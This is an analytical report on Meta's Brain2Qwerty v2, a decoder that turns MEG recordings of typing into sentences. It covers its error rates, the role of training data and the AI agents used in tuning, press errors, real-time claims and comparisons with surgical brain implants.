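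Fluency alone improves the word error rate much less, because a word counts only if it is exactly right and in the right order. A generic sentence may share "the" or "was" with the target, but it will get nearly every other word wrong. Two of the systems have rates above 100% even with real MEG because they produce extra words. A fluent but unrelated sentence will usually score close to 100% or worse, so version 2's average of 39% is far below what fluency alone would normally achieve.

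How well a language model can guess without brain data depends on the sentences. In the tests by Jayalath and Parker Jones, its error rate without brain data was 73.8% on simple patient requests and 91.8% on a wider range of questions and statements. Version 2 has neither the small vocabulary nor the known sentence lengths of those tests, so Qwen3 would probably get more than 90% of words wrong without brain data, unless the test sentences were very predictable or Qwen3 had seen them before. A noise test would measure the actual error rate.

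A decoded sentence can convey useful meaning even when every word is wrong. Landau and colleagues give the example of "That will do", which their system decoded as "Yes! That's cool". A listener would still learn that the person was satisfied. According to The Decoder, version 2's developers consider the word and semantic error rates more relevant than the character error rate.

A semantic error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the score for noise. The improvement over noise also depends on the measure. Landau and colleagues' system improved on noise by only about one point in BERTScore, but by six points on a measure based on the same kind of embedding it had been trained to predict. On the second measure, it improved on noise by more than the word decoder did.

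### When the user cannot easily object

For someone who can't speak, an invented sentence like the one about the stairs could be a false statement in their name, which is more serious than one bad result in a study. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) describes the aim of speech interfaces as fast, reliable and controllable communication, not just accurate classification of brain signals.

Readers can tell that garbled text contains errors. A nurse who reads "cars are nit allowrd on tgis roaf" can work out most of the message and knows to ask about the rest. But nothing in "Had she not fallen down the stairs" shows that it is wrong, so the nurse might start asking who fell. The output with fewer word errors can therefore be more dangerous in a particular case, even if it is more useful on average.

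Errors do more harm when a computer reads the decoded text aloud. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes an implant trial in which a man with ALS saw the decoded words on a screen, and then software spoke them in a voice designed to sound like his own before the disease. That system reached 97.5% accuracy. If a system with an average word error rate of 39% were used this way, listeners would often hear the user's own voice say things the user didn't mean.

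Users would have difficulty objecting through the same decoder, because it may also decode "no, that is wrong" as something else. A separate signal, such as an eye movement or a reliable yes-or-no response, would let the user approve each sentence before anyone else sees or hears it. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* likewise notes that live communication increasingly depends on feedback and user control as well as accuracy.

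Having the user approve each sentence would prevent false statements, but it could be slow. Version 2 decoded 28% of its best participant's sentences perfectly. If every attempt had that chance of success, a user who insisted on perfect sentences would need an average of 3.6 attempts per sentence. The real number would probably be higher, because some sentences are harder to decode and would fail repeatedly.

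Error rates also don't measure how much harm an error does. Dropping "not" from "I do not want the operation" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, but the word error rate is only 17% because one of six words is missing. Replacing "the" with "an" gives the same error rate and is harmless.

Developers could make invented sentences easier to spot by displaying the encoder's characters beside the final sentence, or by flagging sentences that differ greatly from those characters. Flagging might mark nearly every sentence for participants with poor recordings, but those warnings would be accurate. Developers could also require the language model to choose from the decoder's candidates, as Madishetty did in one version of the muscle decoder.

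Repetition could also help. When Jayalath and Parker Jones had five recordings of each word, they gave the brain data more weight if the recordings agreed. This lowered the word error rate from 49.3% to 36.6%. A user of a system like version 2 could attempt an important sentence twice. If the outputs differed, at least one would be wrong. Matching outputs would deserve more trust, though a language model that assigns one sentence a high probability could produce it both times.

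## What changed between the versions and what produced the gain

The researchers changed the participants, language, task and almost every part of the decoder between the two versions. The table compares version 1's MEG experiment with version 2. The recording times for version 1 come from *DECOMEG* and the error rates from The Decoder.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with usable MEG | 19 | 9 |
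| MEG per person | about 1 hour | 10 hours |
| MEG in total | about 21.5 hours | 90 hours |
| Sentences typed | 5,100, from 128 distinct ones | 22,000, far more varied |
| Language | Spanish | English |
| How participants received a sentence | read it on a screen | heard it |
| Timing information | exact time of every key press | none within the typing period |
| Encoder | convolutional module and transformer, on half-second windows | convolutional network and conformer, on a continuous recording |
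| Word stage | none | aligner |
| Language model | n-gram model of up to nine characters | fine-tuned Qwen3-4B |
| Output | one character per key press | a sentence of any length |
| Headline metric | character error rate, 29% | word error rate, 39% |

### Mistakes in the press coverage

The Next Web wrongly reports that version 2 needs to know when each key was pressed. The Decoder and i-SCOOP correctly describe this as a limitation of version 1. The Next Web may have confused the two versions because version 1's paper appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in the same month that version 2 was released.

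A convolutional encoder, a transformer and a character-level language model are the three stages of version 1, but the website gmagazine attributes them to version 2. InfoQ makes a smaller mistake by describing version 2 as a decoder of EEG or MEG, since only version 1 worked with EEG.

### Why the headline scores cannot be subtracted

Version 1's headline score of 29% and version 2's of 39% can't be compared directly, because the first counts characters and the second counts words. Three articles comparing the versions disagree on the size of the improvement. *Text Without Typing* gives version 1 a word error rate of 43%, but that figure belongs to version 2's encoder with an n-gram model. The Next Web reports that version 1 reached at most around 48% accuracy, which is an error rate of 52% if that figure counts words. InfoQ calls version 2's word error rate nearly twice as good, which would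 put version 1's just under 78%. By these figures, the improvement is 4, 13 or almost 39 percentage points.

Version 2 has a slightly higher character error rate than version 1, 31% compared with 29%, but the comparison isn't fair. Version 1 had the keystroke times and simpler sentences, while version 2's language model makes more words correct but fewer characters. To compare the two designs, researchers would have to run both on the same recordings.

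### What more recordings bought

Version 2 used about four times as much data in total as version 1, 90 hours compared with 21.5, and about four times as many typed sentences. The tenfold increase often cited is per person.

Version 1 had already shown that the amount of data mattered. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* reports that when its developers retrained it on smaller samples, the character error rate fell steadily as the samples grew, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two. Common letters were much easier to decode than rare ones. Z, K and W each made up less than 0.1% of the 193,000 characters, or roughly 100 to 150 examples, and version 1 did no better than chance on them. Longer recordings provide more examples of every letter. But K and W are far more common in English than in Spanish, so the change of language alone would have helped with those two.

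For version 2, *Text Without Typing* reports that the encoder's character error rate fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of training data to roughly 25% with 90 hours. Zhang and colleagues describe the relation between accuracy and data as log-linear, which means that each doubling of the data brings the same improvement. Going from 20 to 90 hours is 2.17 doublings, so each one removes about 11.5 percentage points:

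CER = 50 − 11.5 × log₂(hours / 20)

On this line, each additional hour of recording helps less as the dataset grows. It lowers the error rate by about 0.8 points when there are 20 hours, but by less than 0.2 points when there are 90. Doubling the dataset again would require another 90 hours in the scanner.

The line also can't continue for long, because it reaches zero errors at about 405 hours. A curve in which each doubling removes 27% of the remaining errors passes through the same two points but never reaches zero.

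| Hours of training data | Each doubling removes 11.5 points | Each doubling removes 27% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 38% | 36% |
| 90 | 25% | 25% |
| 180 | 13% | 18% |
| 360 | 2% | 13% |

Between 20 and 90 hours, the curves are never much more than two points apart, so rounded results from that range can't distinguish them. At 360 hours, one curve predicts almost no errors, while the other predicts that the encoder still gets about one character in eight wrong. The predictions are also sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the encoder's final error rate is 28%, as The Decoder reports, each doubling of the hours removes only 10 points.

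Meta suggests that "data scaling alone" could further narrow the gap to surgical implants. Performance had not plateaued by 90 hours, which supports collecting more data, and both curves predict a useful gain from the next doubling. Predictions beyond that depend mostly on the choice of curve.

Total hours also don't show who provided the data. Researchers could reach 180 hours by recording the same nine people for ten more hours each, or by recording nine new people. More data from the same people would mainly improve the system for them, while data from new people would expose it to more of the differences between brains. *Text Without Typing* doesn't specify whether the 20-hour dataset contained a little data from everyone or all the data from two people, so its figures can't show whether the improvement came from more data per person or from more people. The figures also don't predict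 how well the system would work for someone whose data wasn't used in training.

### Training on nine people together

Combining recordings from different people could have made the decoder worse. *The Brain's Bitter Lesson*, a paper on decoding speech from MEG, says brain data is difficult to pool because anatomy, task design and scanning hardware differ. Version 2 avoided at least the differences in task, because all nine participants did the same one, but its developers still had to deal with differences in anatomy.

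*Text Without Typing* reports that pooling training data from all participants, instead of using one person's data, lowered the median word error rate from 66.5% to 47.8%. That is 28% fewer word errors, with no additional recordings of that person.

These figures probably don't describe the finished system. If its median were 47.8%, at least five of the nine participants would have had that rate or a higher one. The other four could then have averaged no more than about 28%, given the overall average of 39%. This is possible, since the best participant had 22%, but it would require an unusually sharp split between participants with low and high rates. The figures fit the encoder alone better. Its average was 55%, and a few participants with very high rates could have pulled it that far above the median.

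If the figures do describe the encoder, a person's own recordings also seem to help it more than other people's. The encoder's character error rate is normally about half its word error rate, so ten hours from one person probably gave a character error rate well below 50%, whereas the log-linear formula predicts 62% for ten hours of pooled data. This comparison assumes that the smaller pooled datasets included all nine people, so that each contributed only about one of the ten hours.

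Research on heard words also suggests that more recordings per person improve decoding. Mantegna and colleagues tested a word decoder that some of version 2's developers had built earlier. They counted how often the correct word was among its ten best guesses from a list of fifty, where chance is 20%. The decoder scored 73% for the listener with about 80 hours of recordings, but only 33% for the 32 listeners with at most 40 minutes each. MEG-XL, a model trained beforehand on about 300 hours of recordings from 800 other people, scored 43% for those 32 listeners, so other people's data partly made up for the shortage.

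Mantegna and colleagues argue that a practical interface must adapt to a new user within minutes. Their competition therefore includes eight listeners for whom entrants get no labelled recordings. A similar test for version 2 would train the system on eight of its participants and measure the error rate on the ninth, first with no data from that person and then with ten minutes, an hour and so on. The pooling result doesn't show how quickly version 2 could adapt to a new user, because every participant had already contributed ten hours.

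### Differences between participants

Version 2's average word error rate of 39% includes the best participant's 22%, so the other eight averaged about 41%. Version 1's results also varied widely between participants, with character error rates for MEG ranging from 19% to 45% in the preprint.

Poor typing explains little of that 26-point range between the best and worst participants. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* reports that, before the n-gram model corrected the output, version 1 got 65% of mistyped characters wrong, compared with 38% of correctly typed ones, a difference of 27 points. But participants mistyped only 3.9% of characters on average. Even for someone who mistyped 20%, the most that the recruitment criteria allowed, the decoding error rate would be only about five points higher than for a perfect typist.

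The remaining differences could come from how closely the sensors fit a person's head, how much the head moves, or how consistently the person uses the same finger for the same key. More training data might help a decoder learn an irregular typing style, but it can't restore a signal that never reached the sensors. If signal quality is the main cause, the participants with the highest error rates will benefit least from longer recordings, and the average error rate will stop falling earlier than the log-linear formula predicts.

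### What the AI agents contributed

According to The Decoder, the developers also gave three independent AI agents, all based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the goal of lowering the system's error rate. The agents could change the code, run an experiment and use the result to decide what to try next.

The agents beat a standard optimisation method by a clear margin, according to the article. A typical optimiser searches only through settings that the developers have listed in advance, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. An agent that edits code can also introduce new training techniques, and the agents' discoveries included two of these, label smoothing and modality dropout. Part of their advantage may therefore have come from having more options, rather than from choosing better among the same ones.

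Such a search can also produce apparent improvements by luck. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no real effect, and chance typically shifts the measured error rate by one percentage point in each experiment. The best of the 100 will still appear to improve the system by about 2.5 points. The agents' discoveries generalized across all participants, which makes luck less likely. The strongest check would be to measure the improvement on sentences not used in the search.

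The same agents failed at an open-ended task. They changed the code extensively, and most of the resulting compute jobs crashed. The Decoder doesn't report how many jobs there were or how far the agents outperformed the optimiser. The developers concluded that human research remains essential for now. Meta notes that engineers selected the final training settings by hand, so people decided which of the agents' proposed changes to keep in the finished system.

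These experiments date from early 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and the version 2 paper appeared in June. Much more capable models have come out since, so the crashes are poor evidence of how agents would handle the same open-ended task today.

Zhang and colleagues list three main ways AI made the system's performance possible: the agents, the fine-tuned language model, and deep learning in place of hand-built event detection. The news coverage doesn't give the system's word error rate without the agents' changes, which would be the simplest measure of their contribution.

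### Data or design

Tory Green, co-founder of the computing company io.net, argued on X that the improvement from version 1 to version 2 came "almost entirely from 10x more training data, not an architectural breakthrough". According to InfoQ, Green considered this good news because a shortage of recordings is easier to fix than a fundamental limit on what MEG can detect.

The encoder's results give this view considerable support. With 20 hours of data, about as much as version 1 had, version 2's encoder got roughly half of all characters wrong. Version 1's networks had an error rate of 38% on correctly typed characters, without the n-gram model. The new design seems to have done worse than the old one with a similar amount of data, presumably because it had to find the keystrokes itself. By the log-linear formula, it needed about 40 hours to match version 1, and the remaining recordings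 put it ahead. The languages, sentences and participants also differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Training on everyone's recordings together doesn't count as a new design either, because version 1 did the same.

In comparisons that held the data fixed, the design made a smaller but real contribution. The later stages reduced word error by 16 points, but only the last four depended on components new in version 2, the aligner and Qwen3.

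Those four points leave out the most important change in the design, an encoder that doesn't need keystroke times. This change matters for practical use, but it made the task harder and probably raised the error rate, so a comparison based only on accuracy would count it as a drawback.

The contributions of data and design also can't be added up, because each depends on the other. A language model can do little with an encoder that gets half the characters wrong, so the four-point gain might have been smaller with 20 hours of data. A design that could only learn fixed windows from 128 sentences might not have benefited as much from 90 hours of varied sentences. So Green's claim is about right for the encoder's accuracy, too strong for the complete system, and wrong about the change that made keystroke times unnecessary.

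A direct test would train both designs on both datasets. The most informative result would be version 1's word error rate on version 2's recordings. If it were close to 39%, the new components would have added little accuracy, though version 1 would still have needed the keystroke times.

### What outside researchers can test

Outside groups can run only part of that experiment because they have the code for both versions but only version 1's recordings. The Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language, Meta's partner in San Sebastián, released those recordings. InfoQ and The Next Web both report that the data are open without explaining that they come from version 1.

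The public collection, *DECOMEG*, is about 262 gigabytes and includes the raw MEG and EEG recordings with the time of every keystroke. Its licence allows non-commercial use. The release leaves out participants' structural brain scans, eye-tracking data and videos to protect their privacy.

With these materials, researchers could train version 2's encoder on version 1's 21.5 hours of MEG. The log-linear formula predicts a character error rate of about 49%. A much lower rate would suggest that the simple Spanish sentences made version 1's task easier. A much higher rate would suggest that version 2's encoder needs more varied sentences or longer recordings of each person. Fine-tuning Qwen3 on the same data would be less informative, because the model could easily memorise the dataset's 128 sentences.

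Three participants in the collection have more than one identification number, and one of them has three. Unless researchers merge these entries, as version 1's code does, a test of a decoder on new people could include someone from the training data.

Meta has also set up a $5 million fund for open brain datasets. More typing recordings from other laboratories would help show how accuracy grows with data, especially if they covered many people, with enough hours from each to compare the effect of adding people with that of adding hours per person.

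## Whether it works in real time, reads thoughts or rivals implants

Meta calls version 2 "capable of real-time sentence decoding", and Road to VR lists real-time decoding among its improvements, but The Decoder reports that real-time capability is still missing. The accounts conflict partly because "real time" can mean three things here.

| Meaning of "real time" | Does version 2 do it? |
|---|---|
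| Decoding a continuous recording without keystroke times | Yes |
| Producing the sentence shortly after typing ends | Probably could, but Meta's announcement gives no processing time |
| Showing text while the person is still typing | No |

In the paper's abstract, Zhang and colleagues refer to decoding from "real-time" MEG recordings. This adds to the confusion, because "real-time" describes the recordings rather than the speed of the decoder.

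CTC training makes it possible to decode without keystroke times. This is a real step towards live use, but a decoder that works this way could still be too slow, for example if it took an hour per sentence.

Version 2 is unlikely to be that slow. A language model the size of Qwen3-4B can generate ten words in about a second on a modern graphics card, so version 2 could plausibly finish a sentence within a few seconds of the last key press. To show this, the researchers would have to feed in the MEG signal as it is recorded and time the whole process, including any signal cleaning.

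### Which stages need the whole sentence

Showing text during typing is harder because several parts of the system use information from later in the sentence. A standard conformer uses the last letters to help interpret the first ones. Madishetty used one in the facial-muscle decoder and notes that the decoder therefore can't output any word until the sentence ends. The Next Web reports the same limitation for version 2.

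The aligner could work one word behind the typist, since it only has to wait for the space that ends each word. But Qwen3-4B receives the complete character string and all the word embeddings before it generates any text.

One way to get live text would be to restrict the conformer to earlier frames, perhaps with a short look-ahead. Madishetty expects that a streaming version of the muscle decoder would lose most of the 14.5-percentage-point reduction in word error that came from using full context. A streaming MEG decoder would probably lose accuracy too, though the amount could differ.

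Another way would be to rerun the unchanged system every second on the recording so far. The words on the screen would then keep changing. Qwen3 would also tend to finish sentences before the user did, because it was fine-tuned to write complete ones. A user who had typed only "the boat" might see "the boat left early". Training on shortened recordings could reduce this problem, and the keyboard log from the experiment would show which letters belonged to each one.

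A typing implant already works in real time. According to the data release for *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, the implant's network predicts a character every 20 milliseconds, and the most likely one is highlighted in green on a screen keyboard. A 5-gram model updates the sentence as the user types. When the user stops, the network predicts a run of blanks, which the system treats as the end of the sentence. In the Brain2Qwerty v2 experiment, the researchers supplied the start and end of the typing period.

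Showing participants the decoded text live would also change what the scanner records. Version 2's participants never saw the decoded letters, so the training data contain no visual responses to them and no reactions to decoding mistakes. Its accuracy with feedback could be better or worse than 39%, and only a live experiment could show which.

### Whether it reads thoughts

Brain2Qwerty v2 decodes the production of typed text, although Road to VR's headline describes it as "thought-to-text" decoding and a step towards telepathy. Participants had to press a key for every letter, and The Decoder reports that the measurable activity comes mainly from the motor cortex. If someone sat still in the scanner and only thought about something, the recording would contain little of the activity on which the encoder was trained, and the language model might well produce an unrelated sentence.

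*Brain-to-Text Decoding* concludes that version 1 depended on motor processes, but infers from participants' typing errors that "higher-level cognitive factors" also played a part. For instance, the brain may still represent the intended letter when a finger hits the wrong key. That would be evidence about how people plan and spell a word they have decided to type, but it would not show that the decoder can decode ideas they have not decided to express.

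This method is unlikely to let anyone read a person's mind against their will. Each of the nine participants cooperated for ten hours, and the decoder worked only on the periods when they typed.

### What a paralysed person would need

Version 2 currently works for people who could use an ordinary keyboard instead. A person who can't move would have to try to press each key even though their fingers don't respond. This attempted typing differs from imagined typing, in which the person pictures the movement without trying to make it.

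Attempted typing works well with implants. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing* describes two people with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs), one with ALS and the other with a spinal cord injury. Surgeons had placed six arrays of 64 electrodes in each person's brain. The system starts with sensors in the motor cortex, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Typing reached 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute, with a word error rate of 1.6%. The slower participant typed up to 47 characters per minute, according to Nature Asia (2026). The motor cortex can evidently still produce distinct commands for different finger movements after paralysis.

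To train the system, these participants attempted to type sentences shown on a screen, without seeing any decoded text. This produces a recording and a known sentence for each attempt, but no keystroke times. Version 2's encoder can learn from such data, which version 1 could not, so the training method could in principle carry over to attempted typing.

The harder question is whether MEG can pick up attempted keystrokes clearly enough. The signal would lack any part that comes from the brain's response to the finger's movement. The cause of the paralysis also matters, because a spinal cord injury leaves the motor cortex intact, but a stroke that destroyed the hand area would remove the activity the decoder needs. Meta describes the intended users as people with brain lesions, and some of them could have that kind of damage.

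Mantegna and colleagues, who work on decoding speech, see "no clear path" to typing-based decoding for people who can't move their fingers. They are right that version 2 provides no evidence that this would work. But the implant results make attempted typing an obvious thing to try, so the objection is stronger as a description of the evidence than as a prediction. Their own approach isn't ready for patients either, because they record people listening to speech and a patient would need to produce it.

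Some evidence suggests that magnetic sensors can detect imagined movement. *Low count of optically pumped magnetometers furnishes a reliable real-time access* (2024) describes experiments in which nine people made real movements and imagined others. The researchers looked for the sensorimotor rhythm, a regular fluctuation over the motor cortex that weakens when a person moves or imagines moving. Under the best recording conditions, the signals were good enough for a practical interface based on imagined movement. But such an interface can work with a few distinct commands, while a typing decoder has to distinguish more than two dozen keys.

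A useful next experiment would be to have version 2's participants attempt or imagine typing while keeping their fingers still. The researchers would have to rule out small movements, since even a twitch could help the decoder. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) took a similar precaution with silent speech by filming participants in the final session and confirming that they were not moving their mouths. If the error rate stayed well below the language model's error rate on noise, the natural follow-up would be to test paralysed volunteers.

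People with weak or imprecise finger movements might be an easier first group to help. The Next Web reports that Meta expects some people with limited mobility to benefit, but not those who are fully locked in, meaning conscious but almost completely paralysed. They would have to imagine movements instead of pressing real keys.

### Where the 8% comparison comes from

Meta says other non-invasive methods reach 8% word accuracy. That figure probably comes from the fMRI study that The Decoder cites, with word error rates of 92 to 94%, since a 92% error rate corresponds to 8% accuracy. In notes on research papers, Matuschak gives the same range for the study by Tang and colleagues, which used fMRI to decode heard speech, imagined speech and silent videos.

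That study is a weak baseline for typing, because fMRI is too slow to separate single words and the participants made no movement for each letter. The fMRI decoder had 16 hours of training recordings per person, compared with ten for version 2, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its low score.

Matuschak also points out that word error rate is a misleading measure of that decoder, which was designed to recover the gist of what people heard rather than the exact words.

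Comparing version 2 with other MEG work removes the difference between scanners. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) reports a best word error rate of 88% for decoding sentences from brain recordings of people listening to speech, which is a word accuracy of 12%. The tasks still differ, so most of the gap between 12% and version 2's 61% could come from typing being easier to decode than listening. The closest like-for-like comparison is version 2's encoder with an n-gram model, which reached 57%.

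### How far behind implants it is

Meta describes version 2 as approaching accuracy levels "previously exclusive" to techniques that require brain surgery. This claim is defensible only for older implants, as version 2 is far behind current ones. According to Mantegna and colleagues, the first implant to decode connected speech from a paralysed person, in 2021, had a vocabulary of 50 words. Version 2 can write any English word.

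| | Brain2Qwerty v2 | Typing implant | Speech implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 healthy volunteers | 2 people with tetraplegia | 1 man with ALS |
| What they did | typed on a keyboard | attempted to type | attempted to speak |
| Word error rate | 39% average, 22% best participant | 1.6% | 0.8% on prompted sentences |
| Text appears | after the sentence | during typing | after each word |
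| Surgery | none | electrodes in the brain | electrodes in the brain |

Version 2's error rate is about 24 times the typing implant's on average, and about 14 times for its best participant. Version 2 had one advantage in this comparison, because its volunteers could move their fingers.

The speech implant has the strongest evidence of practical use. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the same man with ALS who earlier reached 97.5% word accuracy. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, communicated 183,060 sentences and kept a full-time job.

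Its highest accuracy and highest speed come from different conditions. When the man repeated sentences from a screen, the decoder reached 99.2% word accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. In those tests, he averaged about 31 words per minute with over 99% accuracy when he tried to speak aloud, and about 50 words per minute with 96.5% accuracy when he only mouthed the words. The average of 56 words per minute comes from his everyday use, where the word error rate can't be calculated because nobody knows exactly what he meant to say.

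Instead, he rated each sentence himself. He marked 53% as fully correct, 13% as correct after he edited them, and 26% as mostly correct. The sentences averaged about 11 words, so if errors were independent, 96.5% word accuracy should have made roughly 68% of them fully correct without editing. Fatigue, difficult topics, long sentences and earlier versions of the decoder may explain the shortfall.

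Version 2's performance could drop similarly outside the laboratory. Participants had just heard all the test sentences, whereas people composing their own messages pause, change their minds and use names. Under the easier test conditions, the system decoded 28% of the best participant's sentences perfectly.

Implants have serious drawbacks. Surgery can cause bleeding or infection, and the speech implant's wires pass through the skin. Mantegna and colleagues write that the people who might benefit most are often the least able to undergo elective brain surgery. The typing implant needs calibration before each use, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. In the same article, a researcher named Chang lists the small number of participants as a major limitation of the typing study. Results from one or two people can't show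 how often an implant would work this well.

For someone who can't or won't have surgery, version 2 would have to beat other non-surgical aids, such as eye trackers that let people select letters on a screen. Neither Meta's announcement nor The Decoder compares it with those aids.

### Whether more data could close the gap

Meta argues from the scaling results that more data could narrow the gap with implants. The claim in the paper's abstract, that scaling could "partially" bridge the gap, is more cautious than the one in the announcement. A non-surgical system could still be useful well before it matched an implant, particularly if the user could check each sentence.

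Non-invasive research also has an advantage in collecting data, because researchers can record hundreds of healthy volunteers without surgery. Version 2 benefited from training on several people together. Mantegna and colleagues note that the leading implant decoders each learned from a single person.

But version 2 would have to eliminate about 96% of its remaining word errors to match the typing implant. Implanted electrodes record the electrical pulses of individual nearby neurons, and more training data can't give MEG that detail. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* identifies noise in single recordings as the main bottleneck for non-invasive speech decoding and describes combining several recordings of the same thing as essential. With Brain2Qwerty, that would mean asking a user to type every sentence several times, which would be tiring and slow.

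The data would also have to come from patients, because extra hours of recording from healthy typists would improve the decoding of real keystrokes but might not help as much with attempted ones. Each new patient could provide only a little data, since Mantegna and colleagues consider about ten minutes of recording clinically feasible. The typing implant needed as few as 30 practice sentences, while version 2 used about 2,400 per person.

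Implants are improving as well. The speech implant's word error rate on prompted sentences fell from 2.5% in the 2024 paper to 0.8% in the 2026 paper, so non-invasive decoders now need higher accuracy to match it.

### Leaving the shielded room

Version 2's other disadvantage is the scanner. Conventional MEG sensors are superconducting and work only at extremely low temperatures, so they sit in a rigid, insulated helmet. The helmet does not move with the head, so researchers using the Oxford scanner described in *MegNIST* attach five small coils to the participant's head to track its position.

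By contrast, the speech implant's computers sit on a cart in the user's bedroom or living room. His carers take about 20 minutes to set the system up each day, and he has then used it for up to 19 hours.

A smaller MEG device would need fewer sensors. Version 2 was nearly as accurate with half the sensors, though The Decoder's report doesn't include the error rate or which half the researchers kept. The result is plausible because neighbouring sensors pick up overlapping fields and so partly duplicate one another. Also, if most of the useful signal comes from the motor cortex, sensors over other parts of the head contribute less. If the researchers removed sensors evenly, their test mainly shows duplication, but if they kept those nearest the motor cortex, it suggests that a device covering only part of the head might be enough.

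The researchers see optically pumped magnetometers, portable sensors that work at room temperature, as the path to clinical use. These sensors use laser light to measure how a magnetic field affects a small cloud of atoms. They need no insulated helmet, so they can sit directly on the scalp, where the brain's field is stronger, and move with the head, which would suit people who can't keep still. The half-sensor test used recordings from conventional sensors, so it doesn't show how well version 2 would work with the new ones. The new sensors have different noise, and the encoder would need recordings made with them.

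Optically pumped magnetometers could make the device lighter and more comfortable, but with current technology a user would still have to go into a shielded room to communicate. *Low count of optically pumped magnetometers* tested how well a portable system with few sensors might work, using experiments on imagined movement. These took place in two shielded environments, both with electronics that actively cancelled the remaining background field.
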